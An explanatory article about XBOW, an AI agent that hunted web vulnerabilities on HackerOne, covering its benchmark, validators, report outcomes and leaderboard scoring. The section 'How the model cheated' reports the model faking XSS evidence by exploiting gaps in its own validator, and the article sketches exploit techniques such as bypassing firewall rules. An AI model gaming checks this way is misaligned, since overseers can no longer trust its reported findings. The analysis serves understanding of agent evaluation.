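# XBOW's first place on HackerOne: autonomous AI agents in bug bounty hunting

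## What did XBOW do on HackerOne?

XBOW is an AI system that searches websites and web applications for security flaws, and also the name of the start-up that builds it. In June 2025 it ranked first on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws to organizations. No AI product had led that leaderboard before. HackerOne ranks researchers by reputation, a running total of the points they receive for their reports. The company announced the result on June 24. By late August it had also claimed first place worldwide for a quarter and had stopped competing for rank.

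### Penetration tests and bug bounties

Organizations have long hired outsiders to run penetration tests, which *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) defines as simulating an adversary's attacks to identify vulnerabilities that someone could really exploit. The tester has to show that a flaw lets an intruder do something, such as open another customer's records. The work takes years of training. Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, put the typical price at about $18,000 in an interview with Sequoia Capital, one of his investors (*XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*). He said the cost leads customers to buy a test only once or twice a year, while their software changes much faster than that. De Moor has a commercial interest in making this argument because he sells an alternative.

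In a bug bounty program, the organization instead makes a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in its systems, without hiring anyone in advance. It publishes a policy on which systems and kinds of flaw count. Some programs are open to everyone and others only to invited researchers. A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) has the same kind of policy but usually doesn't pay. HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP* likens it to "see something, say something" for the internet. The organization explains how to report a flaw and promises not to take legal action against people who do. The reward is typically thanks and public recognition, and occasionally a T-shirt or water bottle, according to HackerOne's *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. XBOW sent reports to both bug bounty programs and VDPs.

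A report begins as "new". If the organization buys HackerOne's triage service, the platform's own analysts review the report first. They try to validate the flaw and filter out reports that need no further review, as one analyst explains in HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*. The organization then reviews the remaining reports. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, for example, the software company's staff review the platform's validation, check that the flaw is in scope and not already known, score its severity and open an internal ticket with a due date before marking the report "triaged". At that point the program has accepted the flaw as real but has not yet fixed it.

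Reports can end in several ways, which HackerOne's *Report States* defines:

- **Resolved:** the organization has dealt with the flaw, and nobody should be able to reproduce it.
- **Duplicate:** the organization already knew of the problem, or a single fix disposes of several reports.
- **Informative:** the report is accurate but calls for no action, often because the system was out of scope or the organization accepts the risk.
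- **Not applicable:** the researcher has not shown a valid, reproducible problem.
- **Spam:** the report describes no legitimate flaw, and may be incomprehensible or abusive.

Most of these outcomes raise or lower the researcher's reputation. Researchers can also close their own reports without penalty until the program marks them triaged. The number of reports submitted is therefore very different from the number of flaws repaired, and XBOW became famous for the number it submitted.

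### The company and its test of August 2024

De Moor was a computer science professor at Oxford before he left to run Semmle, a company whose product found flaws in source code. GitHub bought Semmle, and there he started Copilot, the AI coding assistant, and led GitHub Next, the research and development division. He told Sequoia Capital that at Semmle, the software flagged possible weaknesses but people still had to work out the attack by hand, which he found "kind of embarrassing". He founded XBOW in 2024 to automate that step. Nico Waisman, a security researcher from Semmle, joined him and became head of security. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, de Moor described the staff as mainly researchers and experts in security, AI and scalable systems. The company had 13 staff when it published its first large result.

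That result came from "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles that security people use for training. Each is a deliberately vulnerable application containing a hidden string, the flag, that only a successful attack can reach. XBOW first tried existing challenges from commercial providers and solved 75% of them. De Moor says he thought something must be wrong. The exercises were well known, so their solutions might have been in the training data of XBOW's language models, which could simply be repeating them.

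According to *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024), XBOW commissioned new challenges from several penetration-testing firms. It gave them a list of vulnerability classes to cover and left the design to them. The firms delivered 104 challenges. XBOW then hired five professional testers (one principal, one staff, two senior and one junior) and gave them 40 hours to solve as many as they could. Its AI system attempted the same set without human intervention.

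Federico Muttis, the principal tester, had more than 20 years' experience and did best of the five. De Moor (2024) reported in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* that Muttis and XBOW each solved 85% of the challenges. The staff tester solved 59%, and none of the other three scored higher. Between them, the five humans solved 87.5%, or 91 challenges, compared with about 88 for XBOW. XBOW beat every human on the easy and medium challenges. Muttis came first and XBOW second on the hard ones, but that order means little because there were so few. *Mako* (2026), a paper on a later system that its developers tested on the same set, counts 45 easy challenges, 51 medium and only 8 hard, so each hard challenge is worth 12.5 percentage points.

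XBOW took 28 minutes. De Moor compared this with the 40 hours that the humans "needed", but 40 hours was their time limit, and he did not report how soon Muttis had found most of his flags or how much computing power XBOW used. Even if Muttis had finished in four hours, a tenth of the time allowed, XBOW would still have been more than eight times as fast.

XBOW had commissioned the challenges, hired its human competitors and announced the result itself. But in September 2024 it published all 104 challenges so that others could try them. Many have, and XBOW's score no longer looks exceptional. In July 2026 Dhakal and colleagues reported that Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, solved 70 of the 104 in one pass with the GPT-5 model, for about $28 in total and with no security-specific additions. Newer models did substantially better in the same set-up.

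The challenges only partly resembled real testing work. The vulnerabilities were realistic, and one of the senior testers said he had often seen them in real tests. But every application contained at least one flaw, and whoever attacked it knew so, whereas most pages on a real website have nothing wrong with them. The flag also showed at once whether an attack had worked. And since the score was the share of challenges solved, false claims lost a system no points. ZeroPath's *Towards Actual SAST Benchmarks* (2024), an analysis by another security vendor, raised that objection and also found that some of the applications gave the answer away. One had the name of its vulnerability class in the page title. Another, a mock food site whose flaw let users reach each other's data (an "insecure direct object reference", or IDOR), was titled "IDOR Eats". The human testers could read those titles too,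 so the hints undermine the realism of the test more than the comparison between Muttis and XBOW.

De Moor told Sequoia Capital that the early challenges came with instructions, such as to log in to an application for medical prescriptions and try to reach another user's prescriptions. When the company removed the instructions and told XBOW only to explore, XBOW found the same flaw, apparently because the text on the pages showed what should be private.

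The challenges leave out much of a tester's work. Dhakal and colleagues point to reconnaissance (finding out what there is to attack), deciding what is in scope, reporting to people, dealing with defenses that adapt, and moving between machines. De Moor himself wrote that the experiment took place in "a controlled setting" and promised results on real applications next.

### From open-source software to live websites

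In November 2024 XBOW began publishing flaws it had found in real software, starting with open-source web applications, whose code anyone can read and run. Its blog posts that autumn first described a way around the login of Scoold, a question-and-answer platform, and then flaws in 2FAuth, EDDI and Zoo-Project. These were zero-days, flaws the software's makers did not know about, so no model could have memorized the answer. XBOW could also run open-source applications on its own servers and make a hundred attempts at one flaw, whereas a customer would probably have stopped it. Each success gave the company new material for improving the system.

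But this was white-box testing, in which the AI could read the source code, which outside attackers usually can't do. Open-source web applications also tend to be smaller and simpler than large production systems, as Waisman later acknowledged. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, people in the security community kept asking how the system would perform in black-box tests, on live websites and without the source code. XBOW could find out on HackerOne, which offered a huge variety of real systems, some 30 years old, whose owners would judge the reports.

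XBOW's work on challenges, open-source software and live targets overlapped, although its own account presents them as successive stages. The company was sending reports to HackerOne in September 2024, two months before its first post about open-source flaws. By February 2025 it had submitted 65 reports, 20 of which it described as critical, and ranked eleventh in the US.

That February, HackerOne formally admitted "hackbots", its word for AI assistants and agents that hunt for flaws. The platform's co-founder Michiel Prins set the conditions in *Welcome, Hackbots*. A hackbot must follow the policy of each program it tests. Its operator is responsible for what it does and collects any bounty as if a person had found the flaw. A hackbot also "must not operate in a fully autonomous manner—yet". A human expert has to investigate and confirm every finding before it goes to a program.

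People were involved in XBOW's work on HackerOne, although the company describes its product as "fully autonomous", with "no human input". De Moor was more exact with CyberScoop, saying that people chose the target and sometimes supplied extras such as login details, and that XBOW then worked alone until it reported its exploits. Automatic checks, which the company calls validators, tested the claims, and XBOW's security team reviewed them before submission, as the rules required. HackerOne's programs cover hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than a start-up had the resources to attack, so the company built software to rank them. It also used language models and some manual work to turn each program's written policy into data. This did not always work, and one program that did not allow automatic scanners expelled XBOW.

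### First place, and the end of the chase

XBOW's reporting sped up sharply in the spring. By the June announcement it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, compared with 65 in February, and its severity counts cover 885 from the last 90 days. TechSpot reported that the flaws were in products of companies such as Toyota, Disney, IBM and Sony, and that XBOW's reputation score was almost 25% higher than the nearest human's. HackerOne's Prins confirmed in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that XBOW had climbed to the top of the US leaderboard by reputation. He took this as evidence that AI can be effective at finding "certain types of vulnerabilities", a much narrower claim than XBOW's slogan that the best hacker in the US was now an AI.

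XBOW timed the announcement for commercial reasons. De Moor (2025) opened *Taking the Top Hacker in the US to New Heights*, a post about funding, by saying that XBOW had reached first place "earlier this year". On the same day, June 24, the company disclosed a $75 million funding round led by the investment firm Altimeter, which brought its total to $117 million, and put its product on general sale. Bloomberg's *One of the Best Hackers in the Country is an AI Bot* (2025) also appeared that day. None of this makes the ranking less real, but the company had a strong incentive to present it favorably.

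De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW had so far earned less from bounties than it cost to run. But HackerOne also gave the company outside judgment of its work, records of the system's work that it could use to improve its models, and publicity. In the Sequoia Capital interview, months before the climb, de Moor said he hoped to have changed web security by the next summer by demonstrating XBOW on open-source software and on platforms like HackerOne. He described a business in which companies would run XBOW continuously on their own software and fix each flaw before release. They would pay a fee based on their number of engineers and could buy extra "attack hours" for a deeper search.

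On August 18, 2025, XBOW turned from pursuing rank on HackerOne to serving customers who wanted to test their software before anyone outside could reach it. Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the company had just reached first place worldwide for the second quarter, and he considered the question of whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one "decisively answered". XBOW would keep using HackerOne to gather feedback and try out its most experimental features. Bloomberg's *AI Security Startup Xbow Now Valued at More Than $1 Billion* (2026) reported that investors put another $120 million into the company in March 2026, at a valuation of more than $1 billion.

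## How did XBOW find flaws and check that they were real?

XBOW used language models to search for flaws and, where it could, ordinary software to check that they were real. The models came from other companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. XBOW built the harness, the software that gives a model tools, targets, memory and checks.

### Choosing targets

XBOW began with the program policies that its language models and staff had turned into data. One program expelled it over rules, and XBOW acknowledges that many of its reports led to no action because of program restrictions. Some concerned third-party products that the organization used, and others concerned excluded types of flaw such as cache poisoning, in which an attacker gets a site to store a bad response and serve it to later visitors. XBOW did not explain whether its software had missed these rules or its reviewers had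 sent the reports anyway. Prins advised programs to rephrase their restrictions on automated testing and judge reports by their quality, which would spare hackbots some of these problems with rules.

XBOW's software then expanded the list of permitted domains to include their subdomains and gave each site a score. It based the score on how the site looked, whether it had a login form, how many of its addresses responded, which technologies it ran on, and whether a web application firewall (a filter that blocks suspicious requests) protected it.

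Large organizations often run several copies of one site, for example to try out changes before release. If one copy has a flaw, the others probably have it too, so XBOW grouped near-identical sites and could concentrate on those that differed. To compare the text of pages, it used SimHash, which reduces each page to a short fingerprint that is similar for similar pages. It also took screenshots with a headless browser, which software controls without a screen, and compared fingerprints of the images. A person then started the agent on its target.

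### The agent's attempts

A coordinating agent guides multiple "solvers", according to XBOW's *AI Hacking Agent and Human in the Loop with Diego Jurado*, a summary of an interview with one of the company's researchers. Each solver gets one part of a site and one type of flaw to demonstrate. XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys* describes the loop in which a solver works. The model proposes an action, such as a command, a short Python program or the use of a testing tool, and the harness checks the action, runs it and returns the result for the model to use in its next proposal. After about 80 actions, XBOW ends the attempt and starts a new solver from scratch. Longer runs sometimes succeed, but solvers accumulate false assumptions, and starting over is more efficient.

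Most leads fail, and a successful attack may need several separate ideas. In spring 2025 XBOW began switching between models at random within a single attempt. Each model received the whole conversation as if it had written every earlier step. XBOW credits this method with raising its success rate from 25% to 55% on a fixed set of its own challenges. Two attempts with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 had a combined success rate of 57.5%. Replacing one of them with an attempt by Google's Gemini 2.5 did not help (57.2%), but two attempts that each mixed the models reached 68.8%. Mixing models from the same company did not produce this gain, apparently because they were good at the same things.

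People stepped in when the agent got stuck. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW set a time budget for certain tasks, and that a task needing more than 100 attempts was a sign that engineers should adjust the model.

### An example: GlobalProtect

For example, one find from HackerOne began when XBOW pointed its agent at a login page for GlobalProtect, a product from the security company Palo Alto Networks that lets employees connect to their employer's network from outside. The agent's goal was to find cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in another user's browser as if it came from a trusted site. *Breaking the Shield*, by XBOW's Alvaro Muñoz (2025), describes the attempt.

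The agent's first attempts on the login page failed. It then wrote a program to look for other pages, using addresses from its language model's training data. One page returned a short configuration message that never seemed to change. Muñoz admitted he would probably have moved on at that point. The agent instead sent the page a long list of inputs that a remote-access product might accept, and the page copied one of them into its reply without making it safe.

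In a reflected XSS attack, an attacker usually hides code in a link. When the victim clicks on it, the site sends the code back to the victim's browser, which runs it. In this case the site replied in XML, a format for structured data, where the usual tricks for web pages often fail. After several failed attempts, the agent put its code inside an image format that is a kind of XML and can contain scripts, and the browser ran it. The agent then found the same weakness in a second input and on a second page.

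Palo Alto Networks first responded with firewall rules to block the attack. XBOW had its agent retest, and within a few minutes the agent found a way past the rules, which XBOW also reported. XBOW counted more than 2,000 affected hosts, but the flaw was not very severe. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2025-0133 PAN-OS* credits XBOW with the discovery and rates the severity as low, or medium for customers who had switched on an optional feature. The attack works only if a user clicks on a crafted link, and the main danger is phishing. Palo Alto Networks knew of no malicious use.

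The agent also found a flaw in Akamai CloudTest (CVE-2025-49493) that exposed files on the server. Akamai has since fixed it. XBOW's Diego Jurado called the flaw critical in *CVE-2025-49493* (2025), but the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute lists a medium score of 5.8 out of 10 (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-49493*, 2025).

### Why the findings needed checking

Language models also report many flaws that do not exist. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an AI researcher at XBOW and a professor at New York University, explained the problem in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. ("Offsec" is offensive security, which means attacking systems to test them.) He said that letting the model run commands to confirm its findings does not solve the problem. In one of his examples, an agent seemed to have stolen a server's password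 file, but a misplaced quotation mark had caused it to read the password file on its own machine instead.

The deeper difficulty is that flaws are rare. Dolan-Gavitt illustrated this with a medical test that is 99% accurate both for people with a disease and for people without it. If one person in 10,000 has the disease and a million people take the test, 100 of them are ill, and the test detects 99. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999. So only 99 of the 10,098 positive results are correct, or about 1%.

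If the test still detects 99 of the 100 sick people, it can wrongly flag only 11 of the 999,900 healthy ones for 90% of its positive results to be correct. That is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 90,000, roughly 900 times lower than before. These figures don't apply directly to XBOW's agent, because nobody knows how common flaws are among the pages and inputs it probed. But when an agent tries hundreds of thousands of targets, many times each, its false finds will far outnumber its few real ones unless its checks are extremely strict.

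### Canaries and evidence checks

Strict checking was the job of XBOW's validators. Dolan-Gavitt recommended asking the agent for evidence and letting ordinary, non-AI code judge it.

The most reliable validators use a canary, a secret string in a place that an attacker should not be able to read. XBOW generates a long random string and puts it in a file on the server, in the database, or on a web server inside the target's internal network. If the agent produces the string, it must have got in somehow, because it could not have guessed the string. The flags in XBOW's 104 challenges worked the same way. *Antiproof* (2026), a later research system, extends the principle to operating systems and the servers that run language models. Its checking code sets a challenge inside a test copy of the target and accepts an attack only if it solves the challenge. People then need to carefully review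 only a small number of checks, instead of every claimed flaw.

Planting canaries in files and databases requires the target's cooperation. On HackerOne, XBOW was attacking other companies' live systems, so it had to rely mainly on evidence it could test from outside. For XSS, the agent supplied a link, and the validator opened it in a headless browser and checked that a particular message popped up and came from the target's site. For an "open redirect", where a trusted site can be made to forward visitors to an attacker's page, the validator checked that the link began on the target's site and ended on a domain XBOW had specified.

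To check for database injection, in which an attacker's input reaches the database as a command, XBOW asked the agent for two requests, one that would make the database pause for one second and one for five. The validator sent both and measured the difference. For cache poisoning, the validator sent a normal request ten times to establish how the site usually behaved, sent an altered request that should cause an error, and then checked whether the site served the stored error in reply to a normal request. It used a separate, randomly labeled cache entry so that real visitors would not see the error.

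A traditional scanner can make similar checks, but an agent can adapt its evidence to the target, for instance by encoding its input the way a site expects. Dolan-Gavitt thought the combination worked because of this flexibility.

The designer of a validator still has to trade off false alarms against missed flaws. Suppose the agent claims that it can read any file on a server. XBOW could ask for one request that returns the server's password file, which is easy to supply but could more easily be produced by accident or trickery. Or it could ask for a program that takes any file name and returns that file's contents. That is much harder to fake, but an agent that has found a real flaw may fail to write the program, and the validator would then reject a true finding. XBOW leaned toward strictness. Jurado said in the interview that XBOW prioritized reducing false positives over getting more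 findings.

### How the model cheated

The agent succeeded when the validator accepted its evidence, and faking evidence can be easier than finding an unknown flaw. Dolan-Gavitt described three ways in which a model got past the XSS validator without a real flaw:

- The validator did not check what type of link the agent had supplied. The agent submitted a "link" that was itself a piece of code, so the browser displayed the message without the target's site playing any part.
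- XBOW had switched off the same-origin policy, the browser rule that keeps one site's code from interfering with another site. The model used this to rewrite the browser's history, apparently so that the message would seem to come from the target.
- XBOW had also decided to accept a message in the browser's log, because some firewalls block attempts to open a pop-up. The model managed to produce the log message without XSS.

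All three depended on gaps XBOW had left in its own code. Dolan-Gavitt said canaries are much harder to cheat because a model can't predict a random string. But the XSS validator mattered a great deal on HackerOne, since XSS was one of the most common flaws XBOW reported.

### The Docker Hub study

XBOW could use canaries on a large scale where it controlled the target. It collected details of about 25 million repositories on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software that anyone can download and run, and ranked them by how likely each was to contain a realistic web application. The ranking used download counts, stars from users, size and the date of the last update. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged whether the contents looked like a web application, whether the project was mature and whether the planned attacks made sense for it.

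XBOW then ran the selected applications on its own machines, planted canaries and had the agent attack each application 100 times for each of four groups of flaws. The groups were flaws that let an attacker read files or run commands on the server, database injection (if the application used a database), XSS, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server send requests on their behalf. This was white-box testing, so it was easier than the work on HackerOne. Staff had to prepare the targets carefully, because if they left the default passwords in place, the agent logged in as the administrator and collected the canary without finding any flaw in the software.

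By August 2025 XBOW had reported 174 flaws to the software's makers, and 22 of them had received CVE numbers, the identifiers in the public catalog of known flaws. Reflected XSS made up 46%. Path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, was second at 10%. Flaws that let an attacker run commands on the server made up 6%, and only one was a database injection. The affected software included Apache Tomcat, a widely used web server.

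About 650 more issues had yet to be reported, so XBOW had reported only about a fifth of what it had found. Dolan-Gavitt said that tracking down maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest part to automate. Some maintainers never replied. For example, the agent found that MapProxy, a program for serving maps, could expose any file on its server, and XBOW saw vulnerable copies running on the internet. MapProxy's maintainers had not responded after 90 days.

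### What validators handle badly

Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged that some kinds of flaw are hard to check automatically. One is a flaw that lets users see other users' records, because a page that shows a customer's order may be working correctly or leaking private data, depending on who is looking at it. Another is a flaw in business logic, where every step works as programmed but the steps together allow something the owner never intended. Prins told CyberScoop that finding these requires understanding the application's purpose and the business around it.

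Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told the same outlet that the flaws such agents find vary widely in severity but are all fairly easy to test for and to confirm with a program. According to HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, the types that hackbots found reliably included XSS, server-side request forgery and flaws that let an attacker run commands on the server. These types fit Ellis's description. The validators therefore affected which flaws XBOW found as well as how reliable its findings were.

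XBOW's staff extended the method by hand, planting canaries in places that only certain users should see, and the agent then found a way around the access rules of Redmine, a project management program. But this takes human work for each application, and it reveals only flaws that leak information, not those that let an attacker change someone else's data. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) uses secret markers to detect unauthorized reading and inspects the database to detect unauthorized changes. The second check requires access to the database, which an outside tester on HackerOne doesn't have.

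XBOW has since worked on this weakness. In February 2026, Adrian Losada Pita reported in *Tales from the Trace* that XBOW's agent had found two previously unknown flaws in the online-shop software Spree that gave access to other people's records. That May, XBOW (2026) described a validator that first observes what each type of user can normally do, then weighs arguments for and against a suspected violation. The company said false positives fell significantly. This validator relies on reasoning about context, so it gives less certainty than a canary.

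Even a canary can produce a false positive if the application is meant to reveal it. For example, many web interfaces for home storage devices let the owner read every file on the machine, so an agent that retrieves the secret string this way has not found a flaw.

XBOW's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025) nevertheless advertised Dolan-Gavitt's talk as showing how agents could find flaws "fully autonomously and with zero false positives". That overstates what he presented. In his slides, he lists intended behavior as a kind of false positive and says that some checks suited to bug bounties produce more false alarms than others. De Moor gave CyberScoop a more believable false-positive rate that summer of between 0% and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. The company's account of its HackerOne work also says that validators sometimes used a language model, although Dolan-Gavitt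 argued that models could not yet be trusted to confirm their own findings.

### Human review

In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches argued that the system was semi-autonomous at most because the security team reviewed its findings before submission, and a person who can veto a result is part of the process that produces it. He took the review as a sign that the AI needed people to filter out its mistakes. He works on a competing open-source tool, which he also calls semi-autonomous.

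HackerOne's rules required human review, so the review itself doesn't show whether XBOW's system needed it. The more validated findings the reviewers rejected, the more the reports' accuracy depended on people. XBOW did not publish how many they rejected or how long the reviews took. If de Moor's range describes results before human review, it suggests that reviewers may have had to reject up to a tenth of some types of finding.

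A commenter on the forum Hacker News raised this omission in June 2025, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. Dolan-Gavitt wrote in the same discussion that every report came with executable proof, "hard evidence that the LLM can't fake". Six weeks later, he gave a talk with three examples of a model faking such evidence, although XBOW may have closed those gaps before it submitted most of its reports. XBOW says its own team closed most of the HackerOne reports that ended as "not applicable", which means its human reviewers had also approved claims they later withdrew.

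## How much did first place prove?

First place proved that XBOW could find real flaws on live websites and get hundreds of reports accepted in a few months. It did not prove that XBOW was the most skilled hacker in the US, because the ranking is based on total points, which a participant can earn through many ordinary finds as well as through a few difficult ones.

### What became of the reports

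In June 2025, XBOW published the outcomes of its nearly 1,060 reports. The categories add up to 1,044, and the company did not account for the rest.

| Outcome | Reports | Share of 1,044 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29% |
| New | 33 | 3% |
| Pending program review | 125 | 12% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

Programs had accepted 433 reports (41%) by resolving or triaging them. Another 453 (43%) had ended as duplicate, informative or not applicable, and 158 were awaiting a decision. Programs had accepted 49% of the reports that had a decision.

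In the same post, XBOW wrote that program owners had confirmed and triaged every submission as a real security issue that required action. Its own counts contradict this. XBOW also wrote of "thousands of validated vulnerabilities" on HackerOne, although it had submitted only about a thousand reports.

Many of the accepted flaws also remained unfixed. XBOW said most of the 303 triaged reports had gone to VDPs that acknowledged the problem but did not resolve it. The company presented the 45% of its findings "still awaiting resolution" as a sign of their volume and impact. Reaching 45% requires adding the new and pending reports to the triaged ones, so the figure includes 158 reports that no program had yet accepted.

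Still, most of the 453 unaccepted reports were probably not false alarms. Duplicates usually concern real flaws, and informative reports are accurate by definition. Only the 36 "not applicable" reports failed to show a valid problem. They make up 4% of the reports with a decision, which is within de Moor's range of 0% to 10% for false positives. If the informative reports also count as failures, the share rises to 28%. Programs considered only about half of the reports they decided on to be both new and worth acting on.

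The severity figures also include reports that were not accepted. XBOW said program owners had rated the flaws it submitted in the previous 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These 885 ratings are more than twice the number of accepted reports. Even if every accepted and every undecided report fell within those 90 days, more than 270 of the ratings would belong to reports closed as duplicate, informative or not applicable. XBOW did not give the severities of the accepted flaws separately, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 54 critical flaws were accepted.

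Results also differed greatly between programs. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion found from XBOW's record that 22 of its 24 closed reports to Disney were valid, but only 3 of 43 to AT&T. According to other commenters, Disney's program paid nothing and covered many more websites, while AT&T paid up to $5,000 and excluded more kinds of flaw. Higher pay attracts more hunters, who find the easy flaws first, and more exclusions mean more reports are closed as "informative" rather than valid. Two programs are too few to separate these effects. But the gap between 92% valid at Disney and 7% at AT&T suggests that XBOW's overall acceptance rate depends heavily on which programs it chose.

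### How HackerOne awards points

A new participant on HackerOne starts with 100 points of reputation. HackerOne's *Reputation* lists what happens after that:

- **+7** for a triaged or resolved report. HackerOne takes the points back if the program later closes the report in some other way.
- **+2** for some duplicates, mainly those of a flaw that the program resolves and has not yet made public.
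- **0** for an informative report, or for one that the researcher closes as not applicable.
- **−5** for a report that the program closes as not applicable, and for a duplicate of such a report.
- **−10** for spam.
- **+10 to +50** on top for a bounty, depending on how it compares with the program's average bounty.

The US board ranks participants by the reputation they gained in a chosen period. According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, visitors can view it for bounty programs only, for VDPs only, or for both together. Neither XBOW nor HackerOne said which view XBOW led. One Hacker News commenter found XBOW at the top of the US list for the second quarter of 2025. HackerOne has a separate board for upvotes, and some critics later wrote mistakenly that XBOW's ranking measured those.

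The choice of view matters because so many of XBOW's accepted reports went to VDPs. HackerOne's list of points covers only bounty programs and "Challenge" programs, and reports to "Essential" VDPs earn no reputation. But HackerOne has a reputation ranking for VDPs, so reports to the other VDPs must earn some, presumably on the same scale.

XBOW's report counts can roughly illustrate where its points came from. If every accepted report earned 7 points, including those to VDPs, the 433 accepted reports would be worth 3,031. The duplicates would add at most 416, if each earned 2 points, and the "not applicable" reports would subtract at most 180, if XBOW had closed none of them itself. The total before bounties would therefore be between about 2,850 and 3,450, ignoring the few kinds of duplicate that carry a penalty. If instead the 303 triaged reports earned nothing, the accepted reports would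 be worth only 910. These are not XBOW's actual scores, and they cover its whole time on the platform, whereas the leaderboard covers a single period.

### Why volume pays

A triaged report that wins the highest class of bounty earns 57 points, 7 for the report and 50 for the bounty. Nine triaged reports without a bounty earn 63. A participant who quickly finds routine flaws may therefore overtake one who spends weeks on a single severe flaw.

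Failed reports do little to offset this. Informative reports lose no points, most duplicates lose none or even earn a few, and a researcher who expects a rejection can close the report first. If every failed report deducted 5 points, a researcher would need more than 5 in every 12 reports accepted to gain anything. On the assumptions above, XBOW's 453 unaccepted reports lost it no more than 180 points and may have earned it more than that. People at HackerOne or in the programs still had to read most of those reports.

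People exploited such incentives before AI agents did. The rival platform Bugcrowd stopped giving points for VDP reports in June 2021. It said that "researchers hungry for points" were swarming public VDPs, and that some deliberately submitted flaws they knew to be duplicates because duplicates also earned points. HackerOne's *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program*, a separate rewards scheme that began in September 2025, also gives no points for VDP reports.

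HackerOne also publishes two averages that are supposed to show quality. Its *Signal & Impact* defines Signal as the average reputation per report, on a scale from −10 to 7, and Impact as the average reputation per bounty, on a scale from 0 to 50.

Signal is a poor measure of the unproductive work a participant causes, because it leaves out duplicates, informative reports and reports the researcher closed. For XBOW, only the 433 accepted reports and at most 36 others would count. If the accepted reports earned 7 points each and the others lost 5, the average would be 6.1. If XBOW had closed all 36 itself, the average would be a perfect 7. XBOW could therefore have had a nearly perfect Signal even though programs accepted fewer than half of the reports they decided on.

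Impact is more revealing. Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW had many solved bugs but a "reputation score" of around 17, which reflected a focus on low and medium severity. That must be its Impact, since its total reputation would have been far higher. A bounty somewhat below a program's average earns 15 points and one above the average earns at least 25, so XBOW probably earned mostly ordinary bounties and a few better ones. But Impact covers only paid reports, so it doesn't measure the flaws XBOW sent to VDPs.

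HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* gives these averages more weight. It multiplies a participant's reputation by their percentiles for Signal and Impact. A hunter with 3,000 points, a Signal better than 90% of participants and an Impact better than 30% would score 3,000 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 810. A second hunter with 1,200 points, but in the 90th percentile for both averages, would score 972 and rank higher. The first hunter would easily outrank the second on the US board.

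### Were the flaws too simple?

Several people in the industry thought that XBOW had won by finding easy bugs. Prins said that tools like it "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, looked at the badges on XBOW's profile and saw mostly basic flaws that automation can find, such as data leaks and XSS. She called them "surface material", though she wouldn't call them rudimentary. De Moor disagreed and told CyberScoop that the company would soon publish more complex examples.

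Both sides tend to confuse how severe a flaw is with how hard it is to find. One of XBOW's own researchers doubted he would have been as persistent as the system was in finding the GlobalProtect flaw, yet Palo Alto Networks rated its severity low or medium. Conversely, a simple mistake can expose a whole database. A third of the 885 ratings were high or critical, so even with the doubts about those figures, it would be unfair to say that XBOW found only trivial problems. But the ratings don't measure how hard the flaws were to find, and XBOW did not publish enough of its reports for outsiders to judge.

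Easy flaws are also worth finding. Ellis told CyberScoop that the internet is full of them, and that systems that can search around the clock do best at finding them. He expected people to face more competition at the discovery stage, which he said "isn't the hard part" of the job. One Hacker News commenter called the idea that XBOW was the best bug hunter in the US "a bit of a marketing gimmick", but still considered the result important. The commenter argued that top security researchers don't want to spend their time on easy flaws and consulting firms can't cover them all, so there is a large market for a tool that finds them cheaply without many false positives.

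HackerOne said individual researchers still found most of the high-impact flaws worldwide. This claim is weak evidence against XBOW, because it compares one participant with thousands. HackerOne also had a reason to emphasize it, since the company sells access to those researchers and was answering customers who wondered whether to replace them with a hackbot.

In early 2026 a former security researcher, who was building a company in the same field, sharpened the criticism by writing that 90% of XBOW's score had come from one type of flaw, XSS. The figure came from a colleague, who had used the leaderboard's categories while XBOW was on it and posted the result on X. HackerOne ranks reputation separately for XSS, so the check was possible, but XBOW has not published a breakdown that would confirm the figure.

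Dolan-Gavitt had already conceded on Hacker News that there was "a lot of XSS", mainly, he said, because it is so common. Microsoft's *Why XSS still matters* (2025) supports this explanation, observing that XSS still appears even in applications built with the latest frameworks, two decades after it became a known problem. Reflected XSS also made up nearly half of the flaws XBOW reported from its Docker Hub study, and other forms of XSS would add to that share.

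If the 90% figure is right, though, the concentration was probably much greater on HackerOne than in that study. XSS was common, but it also suited XBOW's method because a browser could confirm it from outside.

### Duplicates and broken rules

Dolan-Gavitt defended the unaccepted reports in the same discussion. When two researchers report the same flaw at about the same time, he said, the second can't avoid a duplicate. Many other reports failed because of individual programs' policies.

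The first defense is largely fair, since a hunter can't see other people's unpublished reports. The duplicates also weaken another criticism, that XBOW succeeded because nobody else was looking at unpaid programs, since almost a quarter of its decided reports concerned something the program already knew about. But a program can also mark several reports as duplicates because a single fix solves them all, and a careful hunter could avoid some of those. XBOW did not say how many of its 208 duplicates were of this kind.

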